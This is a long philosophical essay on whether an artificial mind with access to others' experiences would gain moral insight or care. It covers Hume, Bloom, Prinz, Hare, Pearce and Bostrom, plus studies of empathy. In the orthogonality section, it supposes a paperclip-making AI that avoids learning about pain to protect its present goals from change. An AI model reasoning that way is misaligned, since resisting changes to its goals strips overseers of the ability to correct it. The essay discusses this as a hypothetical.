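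Animals' own choices are a better check because they depend less on what people assume. In an experiment published in 2000, lame broiler chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they took. A machine that learned to predict from a chicken's gait how much painkiller it would choose would be learning from the chickens themselves. Such choices are about as close as an animal can come to rating how it feels, though they are better evidence of which chickens are worse off than of how bad their experience is.

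Language models have no such source, so their strong results on stories people tell about themselves give little reason to trust their judgments of what a hen feels.

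## The case that knowing an experience is not knowing what is right

Sceptics about access say that a machine could know what every creature feels and still might have no idea what anyone ought to do. It could know what a hen feels, as well as the pain of the man in the waiting room, the nurse's tiredness and the boredom of the patient behind him. The sceptics can grant that this knowledge is perfect, because they think moral judgment needs something else as well.

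### From "this hurts" to "this ought not to be done"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. "This man is in agony" does not logically imply "the nurse ought to see him next". The inference also needs a premise such as "nurses ought to treat the worst pain first", which does not report anyone's feelings. A longer record of people's feelings would not supply this premise, because every entry would still describe what somebody feels.

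Pain may be a special case, though. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that a person in severe pain has a reason to want it to stop just because of how it feels, and that everyone else has some reason to want this too. If he was right, nobody could fully grasp the man's agony without also grasping a reason to relieve it. This is a plausible reply to Hume, because someone who agreed that the man was in agony but saw no reason to help him would seem to have misunderstood something.

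But the reply yields only one reason, and a decision usually depends on several. A doctor who sets a broken arm causes severe pain and is right to do so. Some distress may not count against an act at all, such as a father's heartbreak that his daughter is marrying a man of another race. A machine could feel all of his misery and still need to work out that she does him no wrong. The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a similar point in *Against Empathy* (2011) about a remark that hurts someone's feelings. The listener may be upset because his own values are flawed, the remark may do him good in the long run, or the speaker may have had a right to make it.

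A person can also be wronged without feeling any distress. Prinz mentions a woman who never notices that a pickpocket has robbed her. If she thinks she dropped the money, or never misses it, nothing in her experience will show that anyone has wronged her.

### Bloom's spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom worries that affective empathy, or feeling what others feel, makes people's moral judgment worse. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, he distinguishes it from cognitive empathy and from compassion, a more distanced kindness that he recommends instead.

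Bloom (2017), in *Is empathy overrated?*, an excerpt from *Against Empathy*, compares empathy to a narrow spotlight that lights up only what we point it at, usually people who are near us, like us or attractive. In 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. People sent so many toys that the town needed a warehouse and hundreds of volunteers to handle them, and poor communities sent money to this fairly rich one. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but Bloom admits he had never thought about them until he looked up the number. He is a white professor and father from Connecticut, and the Newtown families were much like people he knew.

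Empathy is also a poor guide when numbers matter. Bloom imagines an eight-year-old, Rebecca Smith, who becomes extremely ill from a faulty vaccine. Anyone who watches her suffer will want to stop the vaccine programme, even if that would cause a dozen other children to die, because nobody can empathise with those children without knowing who they are.

The experimental support for these complaints is uneven. Prinz cites a brain-imaging study in which white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to the pain of their own group, and an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people who empathised with a patient on a waiting list moved her ahead of others who had waited longer. The evidence that people favour a single identified victim over a large group is weaker than its fame suggests. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that an analysis of 41 earlier results put the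 average effect at only a tenth of a standard deviation, and that a large later experiment found no effect on hypothetical donations.

Some psychologists also doubt that people have to choose between empathy and fairness. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical reasoning versus empathic bias* that empathy and rational giving are compatible. Pity for Rebecca might lead someone to read about vaccine safety and end up defending the programme. Bloom accepts that empathy sometimes does good. He claims only that it does more harm than good and that we have better alternatives.

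Bloom's argument partly supports the case for artificial minds. If affective empathy distorts judgment, a machine that knew what people felt without feeling it too might judge better. It would have the cognitive empathy that Bloom does not object to, though it would still need something like compassion.

### Prinz on judging without empathy

Prinz agrees with Bloom that empathy is biased, but his main argument would apply even if it weren't. Hume thought that we disapprove of an act because we share the feelings of those it affects. Prinz replies that we often disapprove without sharing anyone's feelings. We condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and we can judge that murder is wrong without thinking of any particular murder. Classifying an act as stealing is usually enough to make us angry about it.

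Prinz says that even when we do empathise, the shared feeling is not the judgment. Someone who empathises with the victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and desperate, but feels anger toward the robber. The shared feeling doesn't justify the judgment either. The robbery is wrong because of the harm it does, and our distress at best draws our attention to that harm. Prinz grants that empathy sometimes alerts us to a harm we would have missed, as when we notice that a joke has hurt a friend, though the friend could also tell us.

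Prinz prefers concern, the worry we feel when we recognise that someone is in need, whether or not she feels that need. A drug addict who has just taken another dose may be blissful. If we shared her feeling we would be happy too, but concern makes us worry about her. A record of her whole life would presumably include the misery that came later, so a mind with enough access would have grounds for concern. But it would still have to decide that her later misery matters more than her present bliss.

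*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality? (2019)* replies that moral competence involves more than making judgments. In *In defense of empathy*, Passos-Ferreira disputes Prinz's claim that children can develop morally without empathy. Prinz thinks that punishment and the imitation of angry adults could teach a child that hurting people is wrong. Even if he is mistaken about children, a machine does not have to learn morality the way a child does.

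Prinz does think, however, that moral judgments consist of emotions such as anger, guilt and admiration. On his view, a machine without emotions could sort acts into those people condemn and those they praise, but it would not itself judge anything to be wrong. He denies only that moral judgment requires feeling what other people feel.

### A mind without a spotlight

Bloom's objection that empathy is biased depends on human limits. He points out that hardly anyone can empathise with two people at once, let alone a thousand, and remarks that God, if He exists, might feel the pain and pleasure of every sentient being at the same time. The objection would not apply to an artificial mind that could do this, because, like Firth's ideal observer, it would feel as much for the children of Chicago as for those of Newtown.

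The vaccine case remains difficult even for this mind. Rebecca is suffering now, but the dozen children whom the programme protects are healthy and will never have the disease if it continues, so they have no pain for the mind to share. To give them proper weight, the mind must predict what would happen if the programme stopped, and knowledge of medicine will help it more than knowledge of how anyone feels today. Bloom's other example has the same structure. Massachusetts used to let prisoners out on temporary leave, and one of them, Willie Horton, raped a woman while he was free. The scheme may have prevented more crimes than it allowed, but the people it spared had no suffering for anyone to feel.

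Sharing everyone's feelings equally also doesn't answer Prinz. A mind that did so would find that a pickpocket was pleased, that he knew the purse wasn't his, and that his victim felt nothing unusual. But it could object to the theft only if it already believed that people ought not to take what belongs to others.

Present systems do not reliably give people even the equal attention that would answer Bloom's objection. In 2024 Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including Bloom, reported in *In praise of empathic AI* that ChatGPT seemed free of several human biases. They found that it expressed empathy equally for different groups, did not tire, and would not unfairly favour a person it had sympathised with. But their tests were informal and measured what the model said, not how it would divide things between people.

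In the spring of 2026, Raiyan tested how 16 models divide money by asking them how much of a hypothetical five dollars to give to people in need. He described either one named victim or a large group in statistics. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the named victim and $3.79 to the group, but they differed a great deal. Llama 3 70B's instruction-tuned version gave $5.00 to the named victim and $4.01 to the group, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the named victim and $3.95 to the group. In another of his experiments, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million.

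He also told the models to reason in different ways before deciding:

| What the model had to think about first | Gift to the named victim | Gift to the group |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 |
| The situation, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 |
| What the victims feel and how they live | $3.51 | $3.22 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 |

Thinking about the victims' feelings made the models more generous to everyone, but it also widened the gap between what they gave the named victim and what they gave the group. Only the instruction to think about total welfare, which gave the models a moral theory to apply, removed the gap. The gifts were imaginary, the differences were mostly small, and later models may behave differently. Still, the results fit the sceptics' view that attention to feelings does not by itself show how to divide help among people who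 all need it.

### One broken promise

Moral theories disagree about how much feelings matter, and the disagreement is clearest in a case where nobody suffers. A dying man asks his nurse to burn a box of old letters without reading them. She promises, and he dies an hour later, comforted. That night she reads the letters out of curiosity, enjoys them, burns them and tells nobody. He had no family, everyone who wrote to him is dead, and she never feels guilty and stays just as reliable with her other patients. A complete record of everyone's experiences would include the man's relief and the nurse's pleasant evening, but no suffering.

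According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. By this standard the nurse did nothing wrong. Making the promise calmed a dying man, and keeping it would only have given her a duller evening. Access to others' experiences is more valuable on this theory than on any other, because only feelings ultimately matter. But it is still not enough, because the nurse's critics and defenders need to know what everyone would have felt if she had kept her word, which no record of actual experience contains. In cases with more people, they also need a way to add up different people's feelings.

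Other utilitarians care whether people get what they want. The man wanted nobody to read his letters, and the nurse frustrated that wish, so these utilitarians can object to what she did. A machine with access to his mind would have known about the wish. But he was dead when the nurse frustrated it, so he never experienced its frustration.

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains that utilitarians and other consequentialists think only consequences ultimately matter, while deontologists think morality sometimes requires acts that do not have the best consequences. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant is the best-known deontologist. He told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. His example was a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone did this when short of money, nobody would believe such promises,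 and the man's plan would no longer work.

The nurse's principle is something like "I will promise the dying whatever comforts them, and do as I like if nobody will find out". If everyone followed it and everyone knew this, her promise would not have comforted anyone. Kant also held that we must never use people merely as a means. If the nurse intended to read the letters all along, she got the box by deceiving a man who would never have agreed to her plan. If she changed her mind only after he died, the objection is harder to state, though most Kantians would still say she broke a duty to him.

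Here a mind-reading machine would know what the nurse intended when she made the promise. That intention matters, and no human judge could be certain of it. But whether everyone could follow her principle has to be reasoned out, and feeling her curiosity or his relief would not help the machine do that.

Contractualism judges acts by principles that people could justify to one another. On the version that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suppose someone proposes that people may break promises to the dead whenever nobody will find out. Anyone facing death has a strong reason to reject this principle, because he wants real assurance about what will happen to his letters, not just a feeling of assurance. The nurse's reason for wanting the principle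 is idle curiosity, which is much weaker, so on this view she acted wrongly.

Access to others' experiences could help a contractualist see how much dying people care about such assurances and how hard it is for nurses to keep them. But in contractualism, whether a rule is justified depends on whether people in those positions could reasonably reject it, not on whether it would upset them. A patient might resent a rule that let sicker patients go ahead of him, but his resentment would not make his objection reasonable.

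A hedonist would reply that we have learned to disapprove of broken promises because they usually hurt someone, and that we go on disapproving even in the rare case where nobody is hurt. A machine with full access to people's experiences would be the first judge able to confirm that nobody was hurt, and it might then conclude that our disapproval was a mistake. That conclusion could be correct, but the argument persuades only those who already believe that an act must make someone feel worse to be wrong, and the machine could not have learned that from the record of people's experiences.

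The case is artificial, since most broken promises hurt somebody, but hospitals face similar cases in practice. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity may never cause any distress, but most people think he should lose his job. Under all three theories, the triage nurse should take severe pain seriously, so a machine that measured pain better would help her whichever theory she held, though it would help her much less with confidentiality and consent.

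### What "greater moral insight" could mean

Philosophers also disagree about what a moral judgment is, and therefore about what makes one better than another. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) asks how the main theories would apply to machines with an ethics of their own.

If there are objective moral facts, as moral realists hold, then greater moral insight would mean knowing more of them or making fewer mistakes about them. Lu thinks that if people can discover such facts at all, a superintelligence would be much more likely to discover them. How much access to others' experiences would help depends on what the moral facts are. Some realists identify them with natural facts about well-being, in which case a machine that could measure everyone's well-being would be measuring moral facts. Lu warns that such a machine might miss part of what "good" means. This objection goes back to the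 English philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that we can always agree that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

Relativists hold that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a culture or a set of values. On this view, a machine could know better than anyone what each culture's values imply for a new case, but it could not have a better overall morality than every culture, because there is no neutral standard to judge by. Lu adds that relativism would be little help to people in a serious disagreement with a superintelligence, since it would explain why the two sides differed but not what anyone should do.

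On one version of this idea, reading feelings would be the most important moral skill. In *The emotional basis of moral judgments* (2006), Prinz argues that the bad is whatever causes disapproval in a community of people who make moral judgments. A machine that could read a whole community's feelings would then know what was bad in that community. But it would be reading the feelings of onlookers. On this view, the nurse acted badly if her community would disapprove of what she did, however little it affected the dead man.

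Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are true or false in the way that ordinary statements are. They think that to call the nurse's act wrong is to express an attitude, such as disapproval, or to tell people not to act that way. On this view, greater moral insight could mean having better-informed and more consistent attitudes, but not knowing more moral truths. Access to others' experiences could certainly inform a machine's attitudes, but it is not clear that a machine could have any. Lu points out that if moral judgments express emotions, it is unclear what the judgments of a machine without emotions would express.

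Error theorists, such as the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, think that moral judgments claim to state objective facts but that no such facts exist, so all these judgments are false. For them, the greatest moral insight would be to see this. A machine could still be better than people at designing useful rules, and access to others' experiences would help it learn which rules made people miserable, but it would not discover what anyone ought to do.

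*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis (2025)* makes the related point that an AI might find moral patterns in human judgments without settling what those patterns are. A realist could take them as signs of objective moral facts, while others could take them as projections of our attitudes or as conditions for rational discussion.

### Lu on superhuman moral reasoning

Lu argues that superintelligent systems would probably surpass people morally. This follows partly from his definition of "superintelligence" as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of cognitive tasks, since he counts moral reasoning among these tasks. He also describes how such systems might do it. People judge the same case differently when its wording changes, and a superintelligence could find and remove this kind of bias. It could work through a problem under many moral theories at once. It could make sure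 its other goals never overrode its moral ones, whereas people often do what they believe is wrong. It could also log every decision and check the log for inconsistencies, while people reflect only occasionally and often don't know why they judged as they did.

A machine could have all of these advantages and know about suffering only from reports. Lu also doesn't require the machine to feel anything. He would credit an AI with its own ethics if it could derive moral principles, form intentions based on them and revise them after reflection, and he defines all three abilities by what the system does. He leaves open whether it would need consciousness to be fully responsible or to have rights. His argument is therefore closer to Petersen's, which rests on reasoning, than to Pearce's, which rests on shared feeling.

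Lu argues that current language models cannot reason morally because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This fits badly with his own approach, which judges a system by what it can do and not by how it does it. By that standard, predicting tokens cannot show that a model is unable to reason. One would have to test whether it could derive and defend principles of its own.

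Raiyan's experiments suggest that removing bias may be harder than Lu expects, at least for present systems. In 94.5 per cent of tests, the models correctly explained the tendency to favour a named victim. But when Raiyan told them about this tendency before they decided, they gave the named victim just as much and the group less.

Lu's superintelligence would also need a moral standard. He suggests adjusting it against data from experiments in moral psychology, but these record people's judgments, which may be wrong. He also says it could simulate the outcomes of every option and pick the best one, but a hedonist and a Kantian mean different things by "best". The machine could apply both theories correctly to the nurse and her letters and get two different answers.

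Access does matter to one of Lu's claims. He thinks people cannot work out an ethics that properly includes other kinds of mind, because we don't know what their experiences are like. A superintelligence might simulate the senses and thinking of many creatures and build an ethics that covered them all. This is the most promising use of access in his argument, since hens and fish cannot tell us what they feel. But after simulating a hen's life in a cage, the machine would still have to decide how much the hen's misery should count against the price of eggs.

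## Whether grasping another's suffering would make a mind care

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued that nobody can fully know what another being suffers without acquiring an equally strong wish about what should happen to himself in that being's place. Anyone making a moral judgment must then count this wish along with his other wishes. Hare would therefore have said that a machine that fully knew the hen's misery had already begun to weigh it. If he was right, a mind with perfect access to others' experience would not need kindness as well.

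### Hare's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Moral judgments are universal. Someone who makes one about a situation must make the same one about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which the people have changed places.
2. Moral judgments are prescriptive. To accept sincerely that one ought to do something is to want it done, more than one wants anything that conflicts with it.
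3. To know fully what someone else prefers is to acquire a preference, just as strong, about what should happen to oneself if one were in his place.
4. Both preferences now belong to one mind, which can settle the conflict as it would settle a conflict between two wishes of its own.

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes "universal" from "general". He imagines that he has promised his children a picnic when an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon. A judgment that he should break the promise can include every detail of the case and still be universal, as long as it names nobody and would apply to anyone in the same position.

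The encyclopedia entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* says everyone's first objection to the second step is that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. The third step matters most here, because it turns knowledge into something like caring. Hare thought it followed from the meaning of "I", because to think of a person in an imaginary situation as "I" is already to side with that person's wishes. Rabinowicz (2009) stresses in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* that the observer must imagine having the other person's body, character and desires as well as being in his circumstances. This is the more demanding of Adam Smith's two exchanges.

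### The car and the bicycle

In Hare's example, a driver can park only by moving someone else's bicycle, which its owner would mildly dislike. Hare gave no numbers, but suppose the driver's wish to move the bicycle has a strength of 5 and the cyclist's aversion a strength of 2. If the bicycle were the driver's own, and moving it were a nuisance of strength 2, he would move it. Hare thought the driver should treat the real case the same way, because once he fully knows the cyclist's aversion, he has an equally strong aversion to anyone moving the bicycle if he were the cyclist. Taking 2 from 5 leaves 3 in favour, so he ought to move it. If the cyclist were a midwife who would lose ten minutes looking for her bicycle on the way to a birth, her aversion might be 8. The balance would then be 3 against, and he ought to park elsewhere.

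These conclusions follow from preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by their strength. Hare claimed to have derived this theory from what moral words mean and what it is to know another person's preferences.

Summing different people's preferences requires a common scale. The encyclopedia entry gives a reason to doubt that a machine could provide one, even with good access to their minds. One person may feel a strong urge to do something and, for no compelling reason, not do it, while another does it without noticing any urge. It isn't clear whose preference is stronger, and a complete record of both minds might not settle the question.

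### The archangel

Hare called his perfect moral thinker the archangel, a being with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". The archangel sees at once all the features of a new situation and the consequences of every option. He then forms a prescription he could accept no matter whose place he had to occupy. The "prole", at the other extreme, cannot think critically and relies entirely on principles learned from others. Hare thought that everyone is part archangel and part prole, and that the right act is whatever the archangel would judge right.

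Hare's archangel resembles Firth's ideal observer, but Hare explained its verdict through logic, whereas Firth relied on normal human psychology. On Hare's account, even an archangel with a very strange temperament should reach the same verdict as any other, provided that it asked what ought to be done.

It might not care in the way people do, though. Hare describes a scene from the film *The Cruel Sea* in which a naval commander must drop depth charges on a submarine, knowing they will kill survivors in the water. He drops them in anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he felt none. People need such feelings because they are often short of time and inclined to "cook" their moral reasoning in their own favour. The archangel has neither problem, so he does not need them. He would count the survivors' wish to live at its full strength and might still drop the charges without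 distress. Hare warns that people who trust themselves to think like this may turn out to be fallen archangels.

### The gap in the argument

Rabinowicz, crediting G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson, points out that the driver's two preferences do not yet conflict. The driver wants to move the bicycle in the actual street, and his new aversion is to its being moved in an imaginary street where he is the cyclist. Moving the bicycle satisfies his wish without going against his aversion, because the imagined situation isn't happening. Similarly, someone who would want fish if she were in Lisbon and steak if she were in Buenos Aires has no difficulty choosing dinner in either city.

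Hare's requirement that moral judgments be universal helps to close the gap, because the driver must find one prescription that covers both streets. If he applies his wish to move the bicycle in the imaginary street as well, it outweighs the aversion of 2 there. The midwife's aversion of 8 would likewise outweigh his wish if he applied it in the actual street.

This works for two people but not for three. In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer wants to cycle to his office, with a strength of 4. Two students are waiting for him and would prefer him to drive, with strengths of 3 and 2. Together their preferences outweigh his. But if he imagines being each student in turn, he compares his 4 first with the 3 and then with the 2, and his preference is stronger both times. By this method, one person's strong wish would override a million slightly weaker ones, because each would be compared with it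 separately.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs, which give these results for the lecturer:

| Method | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the strongest wish to every position | 4 beats 3, and 4 beats 2 | Cycle |
| Pretend not to know which of the three people one is (Persson) | (4 − 3 − 2) ÷ 3 = −⅓ | Drive |
| Alter the three wishes as little as possible until they agree (Rabinowicz and Strömberg) | Each becomes the average, −⅓ | Drive |
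| Treat every wish as a reason in all three positions (Elstein) | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 | Drive |

The last three give the utilitarian answer, but each has a problem. Persson's makes the lecturer ignore something he knows, which is an odd requirement for a mind whose merit is knowing more than others. Rabinowicz objects that a conclusion drawn from premises we only pretend to accept is itself only a pretence.

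Rabinowicz's own repair, developed with Bertil Strömberg, depends on how one measures the size of a change. Moving all three wishes to their average is the smallest change if one squares the three individual changes before adding them, as one does to calculate straight-line distance. If one adds them without squaring, the smallest change is to move the wishes to the middle value. For wishes of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act, but the middle value is 0, which is neutral. Rabinowicz admits that he doesn't know why the squared measure should be the right one. It gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarians have no such concern. Daniel Elstein's suggestion stays closest to Hare, but Rabinowicz cannot find what entitles the lecturer to turn each person's wish into a moral reason.

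Zeno Vendler thought there was no gap. On his view, the driver who imagines being the cyclist is looking at the actual street from another perspective, so the two preferences concern the same event and do conflict. Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it undermines the third step. People endorse the wishes they would have in other circumstances because they care about themselves. If the driver is imagining another person's life, rather than his own in other circumstances, caring about himself gives him no reason to endorse the cyclist's wishes.

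So knowing other people's preferences does not by itself lead to the utilitarian verdict. Each repair to the argument adds some form of impartiality, such as pretending to be ignorant or a rule that every position counts equally. An impartial archangel could make good use of its knowledge, but that knowledge would not have made it impartial.

### Daskal's narrower version

Bad preferences are also a problem for the third step. Someone can know that he would enjoy hurting people if he were a sadist without wanting his imagined self to get his way. Rabinowicz concludes that the step at least needs qualifying.

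Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a restricted argument of the same kind. Hare treated prescriptions as expressions of preferences, but Daskal separates them, which gives people some critical distance from what they happen to want. One then has to take on something closer to what the other person would prescribe if they properly understood what matters. Suppose a patient asks for very little pain relief because her parents taught her that her pain was a nuisance to others. A machine that copied her preferences exactly would undertreat her. On Daskal's view, the nurse may have to give the patient's interests more weight than the patient herself does.

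Daskal thinks the restricted argument constrains moral judgments in important ways but does not establish utilitarianism without further premises. The argument also makes moral insight depend on more than access to a person's experiences, since someone has to judge which of her preferences reflect a proper understanding of her own worth.

### People who know and don't care

Even the full argument applies only to people who ask what they ought to do, and Hare accepted that anyone can escape it by declining to make moral judgments. He had been a prisoner of war on the Burma railway. In an unpublished paper from around 1950, he imagined himself as an interpreter trying to persuade a Japanese camp commander not to send sick men out to work. Once he had made the commander see exactly what each choice would bring about, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose".

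Sociopaths seem to know what they are doing to others and do it anyway. Pearce replied that they know only that their victims suffer, and do not adequately represent how the suffering feels. *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his posts on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a fuller version of this answer. He grants that psychopaths can often predict people's behaviour better than those people can themselves, and that they are not ignorant in the way Descartes was when he took the cries of vivisected dogs for the noises of a machine. But he says they cannot represent another's state as though it were literally their own.

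Pearce applies this even to someone who enjoys watching others squirm. He says that natural opioids in the onlooker's brain make his picture of the victim's state pleasant, and that the picture is false because panic is not pleasant. He compares this to stimulating a part of the brain that makes everything seem funny, so that a man might laugh while his own child drowned.

The comparison is ingenious, but a man can enjoy someone's panic without believing that panic is enjoyable. He may be pleased because he knows how horrible it is for the victim. His understanding of the panic could be accurate, and his pleasure a separate response to it. Pearce also writes that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". If indifference always counts as proof of poor understanding, no counterexample is possible, and the claim becomes true by Pearce's definition of "understand".

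### Jill and Jane

The posts also contain Pearce's argument that it is irrational to ignore suffering one cannot feel. It began as an objection to a guide to decision theory whose example of rational choice was a woman called Jane choosing a hamburger. He thought Jane had ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit. To make the point clearer, he asked his opponents to imagine Jane and another woman, Jill, in a slaveholding society.

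Jill and Jane both own slaves and want a comfortable life, and neither believes in objective moral facts. Each knows that her slaves want freedom more strongly than she wants comfort, but she can't feel their wish as she feels her own. Jill frees her slaves because their preference is stronger. Jane acts on her own preference, reasoning that the slaves have no means of getting what they want. Pearce thinks only Jill is ideally rational, because Jane treats a limit on what she can feel as if it showed that her own wishes mattered more.

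He supports this with a comparison to saving for old age. Jill cannot now feel her elderly self's wish to avoid poverty, but it would be irrational for her to raid her pension for that reason. If she should take her future self's preferences into account even though she cannot feel them, he sees no reason for her to ignore somebody else's.

An obvious difference is that Jill will become the pensioner, whereas Jane will never become one of her slaves. Pearce would answer that this matters only to someone under the egocentric illusion. But Jane can agree that the universe has no centre and that her slaves' wishes are as real as hers, and still care more about her own comfort. Other commenters made the related objection that a preference affects what an agent does only if something connects it to the agent's planning. In humans, natural selection made some of these connections, especially to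 the wishes of relatives, but a mind that people designed from scratch might have none.

The example also raises a problem for the case for access. Jill and Jane have the same knowledge, and Jill does the right thing without feeling what her slaves feel. The difference is that Jill gives equal weight to equal preferences. Pearce expects that if technology let people feel each other's preferences directly, Jane's choice would become plainly irrational. She might also find it harder to make. But a machine could already follow Jill's rule by estimating what others want, and a machine like Jane would not lack information.

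### Modelling a feeling without having it

Gordon Worley objected to Pearce that a superintelligence might not model others with the machinery it uses for itself. This explains how a machine could end up like Jane. When a man winces at a stranger's broken leg, his brain is probably using some of the same processes that would respond to his own injury, and those processes are already linked to wanting the pain to stop. A weather model can represent a storm in great detail without producing any rain. If a machine represented pain in that way, it could keep learning more about pain without that knowledge ever motivating it.

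In the website reply to Worley, the author also wrote that a full-spectrum superintelligence would not accept "Closed Individualism", the common belief that each of us is a separate subject who stays the same one throughout life. Without that belief, the author argued, a rational mind would have no reason to favour its own welfare and would aim at everyone's. This would answer the point that the slaves will never be Jane, but it relies on a disputed theory of the self and assumes that the mind cares about welfare in the first place. A machine that wanted only paperclips could give up the belief in separate selves and keep making paperclips.

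The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues drew from stories about fictional characters also affected which activities a language model preferred, so that model uses some of the same machinery to represent a character's emotions and to make its own choices. Worley thought this kind of connection might be missing, but having it doesn't amount to concern. An accurate picture of an angry man might make a machine more hostile instead of more helpful.

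### Any intelligence, almost any goal

The general claim behind these objections is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defined in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for counting sand as well as for curing disease.

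The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom did not think it depended on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He allowed that there may be moral facts that nobody can fully understand without being moved by them, but a machine could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

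Bostrom borrowed an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom was willing to leave that open, because the man might still plan brilliantly. Bostrom could say the same of Jane, who may run a very efficient plantation even if Pearce is entitled to call her irrational.

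Pearce and Bostrom therefore disagree less than they seem to. Pearce accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and people into paperclips without insight into what this was like for them. But he denies that a mind could fully grasp agony and carry on regardless. He writes that a paperclip maker consumed by unbearable agony would stop, and that a mind that discovered pain and pleasure for the first time would surely revise its goals.

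This may be true of a machine that was itself in agony, but Bostrom gave a reason to think that a machine would avoid learning what agony is like. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. If a paperclip maker foresaw that sharing people's pain would make it lose interest in paperclips, it would have a good reason not to share that pain. Pearce concedes that such a machine might have no motive to learn about pain and pleasure, but replies that it would then be ignorant of something fundamental and not truly superintelligent. It could still be very dangerous. Bostrom did list situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, such as when the change would lead others to trust it to keep a bargain. Another is when the agent already has the goal of becoming compassionate, but somebody would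 have to give it that goal first.

Some writers reject or weaken the thesis. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom with Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the capacity to reason about means might also lead to real moral insight. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs and what an organism learns depends on what it values. But this would show only that evolved intelligence comes with some values. Those values need not include concern for others, just as a wolf's don't include concern for sheep.

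*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any goal and level of intelligence can go together in any environment, from a weak one, in which each pair need only be possible in some environment. If a permanent link to the pain of everyone around it always changed a machine's goals, the strong version would be false. The weak version could still be true, because the same machine might make paperclips on an empty planet. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes another possibility, in which a mind that kept revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable sets, rather than keep its original goals or arrive at a single true morality. Some of these sets might include concern for others, and designers would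 then have to start the machine near one of them.

Bostrom was describing which minds are possible, and he did not say that they are all equally likely. He thought an emulation of a human brain might inherit the motives of the person it copied. Access to others' suffering would be more likely to produce concern in a mind that did, because it would already connect others' pain with its own wishes, as most people do.

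### People who feel what they see

Pearce's best human example was mirror-touch synaesthesia, which affects perhaps one or two people in a hundred. In 2007 the psychologists Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward gave an empathy questionnaire to ten people with the condition. The ten scored higher than comparison groups on emotional reactivity, or how strongly people respond to others' feelings, but no higher on cognitive empathy or social skills.

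Later results were mixed. In 2016 Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues studied the largest group up to then and found no increase in empathy. They also found that the condition can occur with autism. In 2019 Kalliopi Ioumpa and her colleagues compared 18 women who felt touch or pain when they saw it with a similar number of women who didn't. The synaesthetes scored higher on an empathy questionnaire, rated emotional pictures more extremely, and gave away more money when dividing it with another player in a game. But their bodies did not react more strongly to the pictures.

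The result about money is the most relevant because it measures what people did rather than how they described themselves. It gives Pearce some support, though the sample was small and women who consider themselves unusually sensitive may have been more likely to volunteer. If feeling others' sensations made cruelty almost impossible, one would expect a large and consistent difference in empathy between people who feel them and people who don't, but researchers have not found one. Pearce could answer that feeling a tingle on the cheek is very different from feeling all of someone's agony.

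The studies can show little about a machine because all the participants already had human motives. At most, the results suggest that shared sensation makes people somewhat more generous if they already care about others. They don't show how it would affect a mind that started with no concern for anyone.

### Psychopathic offenders

One clear case of a mind that grasped suffering and did not care would show that such a mind is possible. Finding more kind synaesthetes would be less useful, because no number of them can show that a machine would be kind.

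In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and their colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched films of one hand caressing, hitting or pushing away another. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands, to find which brain areas responded when the men experienced this themselves. When the men simply watched the films, these areas responded less in the offenders than in the others. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the offenders' responses rose and most of the difference disappeared.

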